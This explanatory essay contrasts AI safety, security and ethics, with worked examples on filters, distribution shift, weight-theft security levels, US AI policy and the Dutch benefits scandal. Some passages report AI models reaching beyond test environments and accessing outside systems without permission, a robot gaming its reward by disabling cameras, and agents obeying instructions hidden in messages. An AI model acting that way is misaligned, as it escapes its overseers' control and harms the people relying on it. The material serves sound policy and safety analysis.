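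It is also harder to tell whether an attack on a language model has worked. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out that a test has to compare whole ranges of possible responses, and that people disagree about how models should behave. For example, one benchmark treats respect for copyright as a security property. Automatic attacks are also weaker, because words can't be changed in tiny, gradual steps as pixels can. A defence may therefore look strong only because the test used a weak attack.

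### One miss in a hundred

A company puts a filter in front of its chatbot to block requests for help with fraud. In tests, the filter misses 1% of attempts. That works well against someone who gives up after one attempt, but less well against someone who keeps trying.

But an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that all of *n* attempts fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. So

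chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

For 100 attempts, this comes to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For 300 attempts it is about 95%.

Suppose the company improves the filter so that it misses only one attempt in a thousand. The chance of a success within 100 attempts falls to about 10%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts is back at 63%. The extra attempts are a small obstacle if a program makes them overnight. The company might do better to keep the old filter and close an account after five blocked requests. An attacker with one account would then have about a 5% chance of success, though this only helps if new accounts are hard to get.

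Real attempts are rarely independent. If an attacker sends the same request 100 times with trivial changes, the filter may block all of them for the same reason, which would put the true chance of success far below 63%. An attacker who learns from each refusal may have a better chance than the formula gives. Once an attack works, the attacker can use it again. Qi and colleagues note that a fault that users trigger by accident one time in a million may work every time for an attacker who controls the trigger.

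For this reason, researchers judge security in a more all-or-nothing way than safety. A change that halves the number of accidents is plainly worth having, but if a defence stops half of the known attacks, attackers will switch to the other half. Qi and colleagues observe that a single attack designed to get around a new defence is often enough to discredit it.

### Accidents and unfamiliar data

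The technical view of AI safety concerns failures that happen without an attacker. Amodei and colleagues gave it much of its early shape in 2016. They defined *accidents* as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems, and explained five research problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- *Side effects*: the robot knocks over a vase because that gets the floor clean faster.
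- *Reward hacking*: the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess by switching off its own cameras.
- *Scalable oversight*: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but not mobile phones, and it can't ask about every object.
- *Safe exploration*: the robot tries out new ways of mopping, but must never try a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- *Distributional shift*: the robot learned to clean offices and now has to work in a factory.

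The first two problems come from giving the robot the wrong goal, and the third comes from a goal that takes too many resources to check often. In the last two, the goal may be right, but the robot has not learned enough to pursue it safely. Amodei and colleagues listed security, fairness, privacy and the economic effects of AI as related subjects for other research.

Distributional shift, now usually called *distribution shift*, has the most to do with robustness. A model learns from one mixture of inputs and then meets a different one. In a simple case, the bank's model wrongly refuses 20% of honest payments to unfamiliar foreign shops and 1% of all other honest payments. If foreign shops make up 2% of payments in the training data, the average error rate is

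0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.4%.

In December people buy presents, and the share rises to 10%. The error rate becomes

0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 1% = 2.9%.

The model is the same as before, but it now refuses twice as many honest customers for every thousand payments.

A standard correction for this case is to weight each old payment, when testing or retraining the model, by how common that kind of payment is now divided by how common it used to be. Old payments to foreign shops get a weight of 0.10 ÷ 0.02, or 5. This works only if each kind of payment is still as likely to be fraudulent as before. It fails for kinds of payment that never appeared in the old data, because the engineers have no examples to weight.

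The benefits office case violates the main assumption, that the right answer for a given input stays the same. Identical wording used to be a sign of fraud, but then honest people started using AI assistants. No weighting of old cases could have corrected for that change. Amodei and colleagues call the assumption very strong and untestable, since a model in use usually receives inputs that nobody has yet labeled with the right answers. They worry most about silent failures, in which a model performs badly while its confidence stays high.

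So they want two things from a model in new conditions. It should often perform well, and it should detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or get input from a person. The second goal is sensible, but it assumes that people have time to review the cases the model refers to them. In the benefits office, the model correctly passes doubtful cases to caseworkers, but they can check only 100 a week.

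Researchers have not solved distribution shift in the decade since. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) argues that earlier work often treated the link between shift and safety as a loose analogy, and tries to connect particular causes of shift to particular safety problems mathematically. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists predictable behaviour outside the training data and resistance to attack among the unsolved problems of language models. It adds that *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, regularly fails to find problems before release.

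### Managing accidents and attacks together

Qi and colleagues argue that anyone who manages AI risk should plan explicitly for both safety and security, even though the sharp line between accidents and attacks may suggest giving them to separate teams. They draw the line a little differently from Lin and colleagues. In their version, safety mainly protects the outside world from the system, while security protects the system from hostile people outside it.

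Their main reason is that attackers can switch off safety measures. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests by showing them many examples of such requests. This lowers the average risk over a fixed collection of examples and reduces accidental harm, but a determined attacker looks for a request outside the collection. The refusals are a safety measure that someone also has to protect as a security asset.

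Some critics think such attacks have mattered little so far, since a chatbot tricked into explaining how to build a bomb tends to give naive and impractical instructions. Qi and colleagues reply that the broken safeguard is itself a security failure. Engineers who learn to protect safeguards while models are fairly harmless will be better prepared when models are more dangerous. The critics' objection is easier to answer now than it was in 2024. Rescorla wrote in July 2026 that existing models could already mount sophisticated cyberattacks.

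Medical devices show that safety rules can leave out security. The US Food and Drug Administration already required manufacturers to manage the risks of their devices, but in 2014 it had to issue separate guidance to make sure that they considered cybersecurity, and in 2022 Congress made this a legal requirement. AI companies may also give security too little attention. Qi and colleagues searched Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of AI security. A word count is weak evidence, since a report can discuss attacks under another name, but Qi and colleagues also found that reports of this kind seldom covered attacks systematically.

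Conversely, a team that thinks only about determined attackers may wrongly reject a simple measure because someone could get around it. For example, an attacker can remove an invisible watermark from AI-generated text by rewriting the text, so the watermark will not stop a disinformation campaign. It can still help ordinary readers recognise text that nobody has tried to disguise.

Sometimes the two aims conflict and a single team has to choose between them. Adversarial training makes a model better in the worst case but often less accurate on ordinary inputs. Vassilev said in a presentation for NIST that no one can maximise accuracy and adversarial robustness at the same time, so organisations have to set priorities. For the bank, a model that is harder to fool may refuse more honest customers every day. Whether that is worth it depends on how often gangs attack and how much each refusal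 harms a customer, and separate security and safety teams would each see only one of these factors.

Safety and security can be managed together and still be treated as distinct. In nuclear diplomacy, the United States often found it easier to share safety techniques than security techniques, because sharing security techniques could expose weaknesses in its own systems. Negotiators therefore needed to know which techniques were which. Similarly, an AI laboratory could publish how it prevents accidents but keep quiet about how it detects intruders.

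### What the narrow view makes possible

The narrow view makes it possible to give someone a job and check whether they have done it.

Suppose the bank's directors ask for a secure fraud model. The engineers can start with a *threat model*, a description of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. Here the attacker might be a gang with 500 stolen cards that can send test payments but cannot see the model's weights. The engineers can then hire people to play the gang and count how much money they get past the model. The directors can set a limit, say £20,000, and name the person responsible for keeping the total below it. If they ask for "public trust in payments" instead, it is hard to see what the engineers should do or who would be responsible if trust fell.

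Regulators benefit from this too, because rules such as the robustness requirements in the EU's AI Act need something an inspector can check. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), who criticize the narrow view in *AI safety is not a model property*, concede that if safety were a property of the model, companies could decide with confidence whether a model was safe to release. Accountability would also be fairly clear, because a company would be liable for harm when its safety guarantees failed, but not otherwise. They think the idea has lasted because it would be so convenient if it were true.

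Even when tests find a flaw, the accountable owner may struggle to fix it. Musser and colleagues explain that a flaw usually comes from a complicated interaction between a model's data and its training, so there may be no faulty line of code to correct. A repair can mean retraining the whole model at great expense, may make it worse at ordinary work, and is sometimes impossible. Organisations may therefore keep using systems with known flaws. Rescorla describes the current best practice for AI agents as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. For example, the bank would cap the size of payments that the model can approve alone.

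Legal responsibility is clearer for accidents than for attacks. According to Qi and colleagues, a US company that put no safeguards on its model could be liable if the model failed and caused harm. If the company followed best practice and a user deliberately bypassed its safeguards, a court might decide that the user, not the company, caused the harm. The company could also argue that the industry has no settled best practice for stopping such attacks.

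Some professionals who defend AI systems worry that the national-security sense of "AI security" is crowding out work on insecure models. While money and attention go to guarding a few laboratories, thousands of other organisations will connect AI agents to their email and customer records. A hospital's agent, for example, may obey instructions hidden in a stranger's message.

Nobody seems to have measured whether this is happening, and the two kinds of work overlap. A thief who copies a model's weights becomes a white-box attacker against everyone who uses that model, and the image classifiers of 2017 did much worse against white-box attackers than against attackers without that access. So guarding the weights also gives the hospital some protection, unless it uses an open-weight model, which any attacker can download and study.

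### A model that passes and an office that fails

An AI system can pass every test of this kind and still harm the institution that relies on it. Suppose the benefits office had written a strict specification before the flood, requiring the model to hold at least 80% of fraudulent applications and no more than 10% of honest ones, whether or not anyone is attacking it. During the flood, the model holds 400 of 500 fraudulent applications and 150 of 1,500 honest ones. It meets both requirements in conditions far from its training data and under attack by a real gang, but the queue still grows by 450 applications a week.

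A stricter specification would not solve the office's problem, whatever pass mark it set for the model, because the caseworkers have too little time. They can check only 100 applications a week, and the model holds 400 fraudulent ones for them. They would be overwhelmed even if it never held an honest application. To keep the queue from growing, the model would have to let through at least 400 of the gang's 500 applications every week.

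The specialists who write the tests know that the results do not determine how much risk is acceptable. Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation on this because it depends on the application. For example, a 10% error rate that is fine at an office with 50 caseworkers might be ruinous at one with five. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls for clearer guidance on how evidence about robustness should affect the decision to accept a risk.

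Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument about misuse. A phishing email may tell an employee that a deadline is close and ask her to click on a link. The malicious content is on the linked web page, not in the email, and the model that wrote the email has no access to that page. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, so email scanners and lists of dangerous websites are better defences. By the same reasoning, a test of the model alone can't show whether an organisation is safe from phishing.

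They limit this claim in two ways. It applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse, and some outputs, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, are harmful however they are used, so the model should refuse to produce them. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Both positions leave room for safeguards in the model, so they are closer than their titles suggest. The useful question in each case is whether the model has the information it needs to recognise the harm.

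A defender of the narrow view could also define "the system" more broadly. Vassilev and colleagues note that the word sometimes refers to the organisation or society around a technology. If the system includes the caseworkers, then an 18-week wait is a system failure, and a good test could catch it by sending 2,000 realistic applications a week through the whole office. But an engineer controls the model while a manager hires the caseworkers, so the office would no longer have one person accountable for the result.

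## AI security as national security

People who use "AI security" in the national-security sense want governments to concentrate on severe harms, chiefly cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and hostile foreign influence, and to leave most of AI's other problems to someone else. They think governments are needed most against threats such as foreign intelligence services, which a bank's engineers or the manager of a benefits office could do little to stop.

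### Why governments, and why these harms

The case for concentrating on severe harms is that some are permanent. A bank can compensate a customer whose card it wrongly refused, but nobody can bring back the people an epidemic kills. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that someone uses AI to make a weapon that kills a million people. That averages 1,000 deaths a year, so even an expensive way of halving the chance could be worth it. But nobody knows the real chance, and if it is one in a million, the average falls to one death a year. The severity of such attacks is a good reason to prepare for them, but it doesn't settle how much attention they should take from smaller harms that happen every week.

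Supporters also argue that only states have the means to deal with these threats. A company can't intercept a foreign agency's messages, arrest its agents or threaten its government with sanctions, and the state has a duty to protect its population from foreign attack. Gekker and colleagues argue that hostile states pose threats to AI companies that no company can handle alone. They want governments to share classified intelligence with the companies, help vet staff who have access to sensitive systems, and invest in protection that companies can't justify commercially.

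An example with invented numbers shows why a company might spend too little. Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. Better security would cost $300 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1%. The expected yearly saving is

for the developer: (5% − 1%) × $2 billion = $80 million;

for everyone, including the developer: (5% − 1%) × $22 billion = $880 million.

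A developer that considers only its own finances will not buy the protection, although its value to society is almost three times its price. A government could pay for the protection or require it. The same reasoning applies to any harm that falls on outsiders, including evictions caused by a failing benefits office. Because this reasoning supports government action in general, supporters of treating AI security as national security still need the argument from severity to explain why hackers and weapons should come first.

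### Five levels of security for model weights

Under this view, model weights are the clearest example of something to protect. RAND (2024) explains why a thief would want them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (the fragments of words that a language model processes). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and can use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

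Weights are also easier to guard than a model's design or training data. An engineer can memorize the design, and much of the data comes from public sources. The weights take up terabytes of storage, and most people who work with them don't need to be able to copy them.

RAND sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and skill and defined a security level (SL) for each group. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

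| Level | What it should usually withstand | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login and standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres and outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that makes weights hard to copy, checks on insiders and two independent layers of security |
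| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed hackers and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors and four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, very strict limits on suppliers and eight independent layers |

RAND built the levels by interviewing 32 experts and listing 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and military takeover. The experts helped estimate how feasible each attack was for each group of attackers. RAND generally placed the defence against an attack at the lowest level whose attackers had a realistic chance of using it. Eight of the attacks were probably out of reach for the first three groups but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may overlook them.

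The hardware limit at SL4 restricts how fast data can leave, so a thief needs a long time to copy a large model's weights. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 2 million megabytes, and the hardware lets out one megabyte a second. Copying them would take about 23 days, which gives the defenders time to notice. But the limit also applies to customers' answers, and at four kilobytes each, only 250 can leave each second. If the company raises the limit to 100 megabytes a second to serve more customers, the thief needs less than six hours. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought they were very useful and would hardly affect legitimate customers, while others thought they would seriously harm legitimate use and still not stop a thief.

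In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. This supports the argument about state capacity, but the experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the measures at SL3 were enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Sella Nevo of RAND and Irregular co-founder Dan Lahav co-wrote both the RAND report and *AI Security Priorities*, so the two works are not independent evidence that companies need the state.

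RAND's security levels address the theft of model weights, not data poisoning or the misuse of a model through its normal interface, and they do not apply to models that anyone can download. RAND also mostly assumes that the thief is foreign. In countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets, the state that is supposed to help companies protect their weights is also a threat, and RAND warns that protecting them there will be much harder.

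### Infrastructure and the technological lead

Governments also want to protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water supplies and payment systems. RAND cites a 2023 US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies could already penetrate and disrupt various kinds of American infrastructure. AI could give more attackers that ability, but it can also help defenders find weaknesses first.

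President Trump's executive order of June 2026 tries to use AI for defence. CGTN (2026) reports that the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to form a clearinghouse that finds and fixes software flaws with industry and infrastructure operators. According to Newsday (2026), the order also lets the government check the most advanced AI systems for national-security risks for up to a month before release. Developers can refuse to take part, but if one agrees and the government finds that its new model can break into a water company's software, the company could have time to repair the software before the model is released.

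The US government also wants to protect the country's technological lead over China, which it could lose without anyone being attacked or hurt. One way to close the gap is *distillation*, in which a company sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The company doesn't need the stronger model's weights, so securing the weights would not prevent distillation.

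In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling AI models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

RAND's SL3 measures include a limit on how many answers one set of login details can obtain. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies avoided detection by spreading their requests over many routes. They shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, used intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions, and switched routes automatically when an American company blocked one.

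The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate and useful research technique, but they object to the scale of the campaigns, the evasion, and the threat to "U.S. technological leadership". They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. The mistake doesn't refute the general accusation, though it is a reason not to rely on every item in the list.

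Whether this is a security problem depends on what the lead is for. If it mainly earns money for American companies, the dispute is about broken terms of use. Supporters can answer that the lead also gives the United States time to prepare defences before a rival has the same capabilities. That argument is reasonable for models that can carry out serious cyberattacks, but weaker for some abilities on the agencies' list, such as creative writing and customer service.

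As a defence, the agencies advise American companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, to make them less useful as training data. An honest customer whom a company wrongly suspects would get worse answers and might never find out why.

### The United States since June 2025

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI would instead help companies develop voluntary standards. It would also test whether AI systems might endanger national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

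The word "demonstrable" makes sense for a testing centre, because its staff can give a model a hacking task and see whether it succeeds. It is harder to test in a laboratory whether a model will weaken trust in elections. But the list also omits the risk that a bank's model will refuse honest customers, which the bank can demonstrate with a simple count. The list seems to reflect a judgement about which harms matter most to the state, as well as which ones testers can demonstrate.

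Lutnick also gave CAISI several tasks about rival countries. It would compare American and "adversary" AI systems, track the adoption of foreign AI, and look for hidden backdoors and malign foreign influence. It would work with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. Other tasks were openly about competition, such as opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and ensuring that the United States dominates international AI standards. These tasks may help American companies, but they don't directly protect anyone from an attack.

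CAISI depends on companies to let it test their models before release. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to share early versions of their models so that CAISI could assess the models' capabilities and security.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies with frontier models should have:

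1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from everyone involved.

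The Accord had no deadlines at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in December the companies agreed on dates with a government task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors' findings, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor had finished any checks.

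The government's approach does not fit well with the argument that states should lead because only they have the necessary powers. Testing before release, the software clearinghouse and the Accord are all voluntary. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements. The government has so far contributed expertise, intelligence links and political pressure, and has made little use of its power to compel.

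One advantage of voluntary agreements is that they need no vote in Congress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. The signatories also left room for compulsory rules later, saying that it may make sense over time to "codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

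### Propaganda from abroad

The national-security view can also cover political harm, at least when the source is foreign. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to study whether leading Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and follow its censorship, and to publish the results "as appropriate".

In August 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick to complain that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing this information (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He said this left a "critical gap" in the government's ability to assess Chinese AI, and noted that some experts put Chinese models only three to six months behind the best American ones. He also cited a Chinese party editor who had described AI models as becoming an "action tool", which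 Khanna took to mean a way of sending party propaganda directly to people abroad. He asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and disinformation.

Khanna also connected the gap to instability at CAISI. One director lost the job after four days in April, and another resigned in July after three months. But Khanna is a political opponent of the administration and relied on press reports for his main charge. CAISI may also have continued the tests without publishing them, and the words "as appropriate" give it some discretion.

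A Republican administration ordered this work and a Democrat wants more of it, so both treat slanted political answers as a matter for a security agency. If a Chinese chatbot and an American one both falsely told voters that the benefits office would run out of money by June, they would mislead voters equally, but only the Chinese chatbot's answer could count as malign foreign influence.

There are reasons to treat foreign and American chatbots differently. A foreign government might be able to make several of its country's chatbots spread the same story during a crisis, and American courts would have little power over it. A US agency that graded the political answers of American chatbots could also become a censor itself. These reasons justify special attention to foreign models, but an American chatbot's answer could still do harm, so someone who cares mainly about voters would want another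 body to examine it.

### Failures without a perpetrator

Some critics object that the national-security view concentrates on people who mean harm and overlooks AI that fails by accident. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) made this objection when Britain's AISI changed its name and promised to focus on harms with a clear perpetrator. The Center compared this to worrying only about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether the plane is safe. If AI malfunctions while controlling a water supply, an electricity grid or a financial market, the results could be devastating even though nobody intended them. The Center did not mind the United States copying the new name as long as the American institute kept working on both misuse and technical failures. Other critics go further and argue that security language weakens safety standards.

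The American version of the national-security view partly avoids the objection. The Accord asks companies to ensure their models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways". Mascellino connects this wording to several incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached beyond their test environments, including four cases in which Claude models accessed outside systems without permission. Khanna raised a similar worry about Moonshot's Kimi K3, which reportedly escaped from a test onto the open internet. So officials do include accidents in which an AI behaves like an attacker, but a fraud model that rejects honest customers at Christmas is still outside their main concerns.

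Defenders of the view can reply that other agencies handle such failures. A banking regulator understands card payments better than an intelligence officer does, and a security agency that tried to handle every AI problem might do worse at the few that only it can handle. American state legislatures are also acting on some of the other problems. Duball reports that they are concentrating on narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions.

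This reply works only if the other agencies have the necessary powers and information. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors, but Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. Information may be a bigger problem, because CAISI can test some models before release, while a state banking regulator may first see them once they are in use. If six banks build their fraud checks on the same new model, CAISI might be the only public body with a chance to find a weakness in time. Lutnick told CAISI to develop tests with other agencies, but he did not tell it to warn banking regulators about unreliable models.

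## AI ethics: fairness, rights and accountability

Suppose someone does warn the banking regulators, the six banks repair their fraud checks in time, and nobody attacks them. The people who work on security have succeeded, but people who work on AI ethics study whether the banks treat their customers justly. The banks could treat them unjustly even if every model works as its designers intended and the payment system runs smoothly.

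*Discrimination* means treating people worse because of the group they belong to. It can be direct, as when a bank counts a foreign passport against a customer, or indirect, as when a rule never mentions passports but disadvantages mostly foreigners without good reason. *Due process* means that an authority tells people what it holds against them, lets them answer before it acts, and lets them appeal to someone who can change the decision. *Consent* means that people agree to what others do with their data. A tax office can't ask everyone for consent, so the law may instead require the office to show that it needs the data. *Accountability* means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision and correct it if it was wrong.

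Ethicists also give security a small role. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Security*, an entry in an index of AI and human rights, treats security as one principle among others and uses the word as engineers do.

### The same accuracy, shared out differently

In a quiet year, without a flood of applications, the benefits office's model might produce these results:

| | Settled residents | Newcomers | Everyone |
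|---|---|---|---|
| Honest applications | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest applications wrongly held | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 12% | 3% |
| Fraudulent applications | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Fraudulent applications wrongly approved | 36 | 4 | 40 |

The *false-positive rate* is the share of honest applications that the model wrongly holds. Fraud is equally common in the two groups, at about 2% of applications, and the model catches 80% of it in each. But an honest newcomer is six times as likely as an honest settled resident to have to wait for the money. The overall accuracy hides this:

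accuracy = 1 − (300 + 40) ÷ 10,200 = 96.7%.

The engineers test the model again during the Christmas rush, then with badly scanned forms, then against people hired to pose as a gang. The error rates are the same each time, so the model is robust but just as unfair as before.

A second model catches the same fraud but wrongly holds 3% of honest applications in both groups. It holds 270 from settled residents and 30 from newcomers, which again makes 300. The two models therefore have the same overall accuracy, and an engineer who measures only that can't tell them apart, however many conditions the tests cover. Unlike robustness, which is about how a model's performance changes between conditions, fairness is about how its mistakes fall on different people under the same conditions.

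Fairness is harder to define if fraud is more common in one group. Suppose newcomers send in 100 fraudulent applications instead of 20, and the office uses the second model. It holds 110 applications from newcomers, of which 80 (73%) are fraudulent, and 414 from settled residents, of which 144 (35%) are fraudulent. Honest people in both groups now face the same risk of a delay, but among people whose applications are held, settled residents are much more likely to be innocent. As long as the model holds some honest applications and the fraud rates differ, the office can't equalise both the risk of delay for honest people and the share of held applications that are fraudulent while catching the same share of fraud in each group. Someone has to choose which to equalise and justify the choice to the people it disadvantages.

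### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dienst Toeslagen, the Dutch benefits office, used a model of this kind. The office, then part of the tax authority, paid childcare benefit to about 583,000 households. It paid first and checked later, which made fraud easier. One criminal group brought people over from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Politicians wanted tougher checks, and in 2013 the office began using what it called a risk classification model.

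The most detailed account of the model is Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report that the Dutch data protection authority completed in July 2020. The model worked like this:

1. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications.
2. Each month it compared applications with those examples, using a few dozen indicators such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre, and gave each one a risk score from 0 to 1.
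3. Caseworkers checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but they could not see which indicators had raised the score.
4. New applicants could wait for their money during the check, and often had to send in evidence.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Parents without it could still claim if, for example, they were French and registered with a Dutch municipality, or Ghanaian with a valid residence permit. The agency could have learned more about who was entitled by checking for the registration or the permit. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore concluded that the indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. It could document the indicator's use from March 2016 to October 2018, though the tax authority said that it went back to 2013. Officials removed the indicator because it no longer helped the model to predict mistakes, not because it was unjust.

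Staff also used nationality outside the model. In January 2014 they retrieved the records of every Ghanaian who had applied for childcare benefit since the start of 2013. They wrote in their notes that they had found no link between nationality and abuse.

Dienst Toeslagen (2024) reports in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* that the model selected nearly 93,000 applications from more than 80,000 people, about 67,000 for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit. Caseworkers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases. The agency did not reassess whether those decisions were right, so this percentage does not show that the model was good at finding errors.

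Many decisions in the wider scandal were plainly wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters for forgetting a signature or paying their own share of the childcare costs late, and demanded large sums back at once. Officials often refused to tell parents what was missing from their files. The authority also had to recover enough money from supposed fraudsters to cover the cost of looking for them, which gave it a reason to keep accusing people. It falsely accused tens of thousands of parents. Some lost their jobs or homes, and some marriages broke up.

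Officials could also label a parent as having acted with "intent or gross negligence", which could rule out a personal repayment plan. According to Dienst Toeslagen, officials applied the label after 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare selections (12%) but 612 of the 66,828 rent selections (1%). A possible reason is that for some periods any debt above a certain amount led directly to the label. If so, the parents who most needed a repayment plan were the most likely to lose access to one.

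The agency also neglected due process. By law, it had to ask for missing information, send a reminder, and wait for the deadline to pass before it stopped a benefit. In a sample of 600 childcare files that the model had selected, 221 parents had not replied fully to the first letter, and staff sent reminders to only 71 of them. In some procedures, staff stopped the benefit when they sent the reminder.

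The model helped decide which parents would face the agency, but the rules and the officials made the encounter ruinous. In one respect, staff treated parents even worse when they had picked files by looking for large benefits instead of using the model, sending only 14 reminders to 197 parents. The government has since recognised 146 of 500 parents in the model's part of the sample as victims of the scandal, and 145 of 500 in the comparison part.

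That finding has two limitations. The agency's own staff read the files, although two outside professors checked the design and results. The study also compared how staff treated people after selection, so it can't show that the selection was fair. An earlier government analysis had found the selection unfair because a second indicator, combining age and citizen number, also had a discriminatory effect. The people the model selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

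Parents could appeal, but appealing often did not help. Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that the Council of State upheld judgments against victims and that the head of the data protection authority accused the court of discrimination.

The scandal became public in 2018 and brought down the cabinet in 2021. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality. It imposed a second fine, of €3.7 million, for a separate fraud blacklist of 270,000 people, according to the Associated Press's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

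Compensation has gone badly too. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports a finding by the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each €30,000 or more. Senior officials had ignored internal warnings, and the mistake delayed help for people the state had wronged. The number of recognised victims is therefore a poor guide to the number of actual victims.

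In September 2026 the foundation that handles many of the claims for extra compensation was settling about 300 a month, but it needed to settle at least 675 a month to meet the government's target of the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026). Two months later a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Three members of parliament have asked the government about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

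The Dutch government kept profiling people after the scandal. In May 2026 the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism urged it to stop using large-scale data analysis to look for fraud and crime among citizens, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). The commission's warning about a risk of structural discrimination is weaker evidence than a count of new victims.

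*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) reviews research on measures developers take to make language models less toxic or better aligned with human wishes. Several papers, including one from 2025 on alignment training, found that these measures harmed members of racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. A developer can therefore discriminate through training meant to make a model safe.

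### Justice and stability

The Dutch scandal is relevant to both broad AI security and AI ethics. A benefits agency is one of the societal systems that the broad definition covers, and this one treated people so unjustly that the government fell. Both fields would also recommend some of the same repairs, such as an effective appeals process, which protects the parents who use it and helps the agency find faults in its model or rules.

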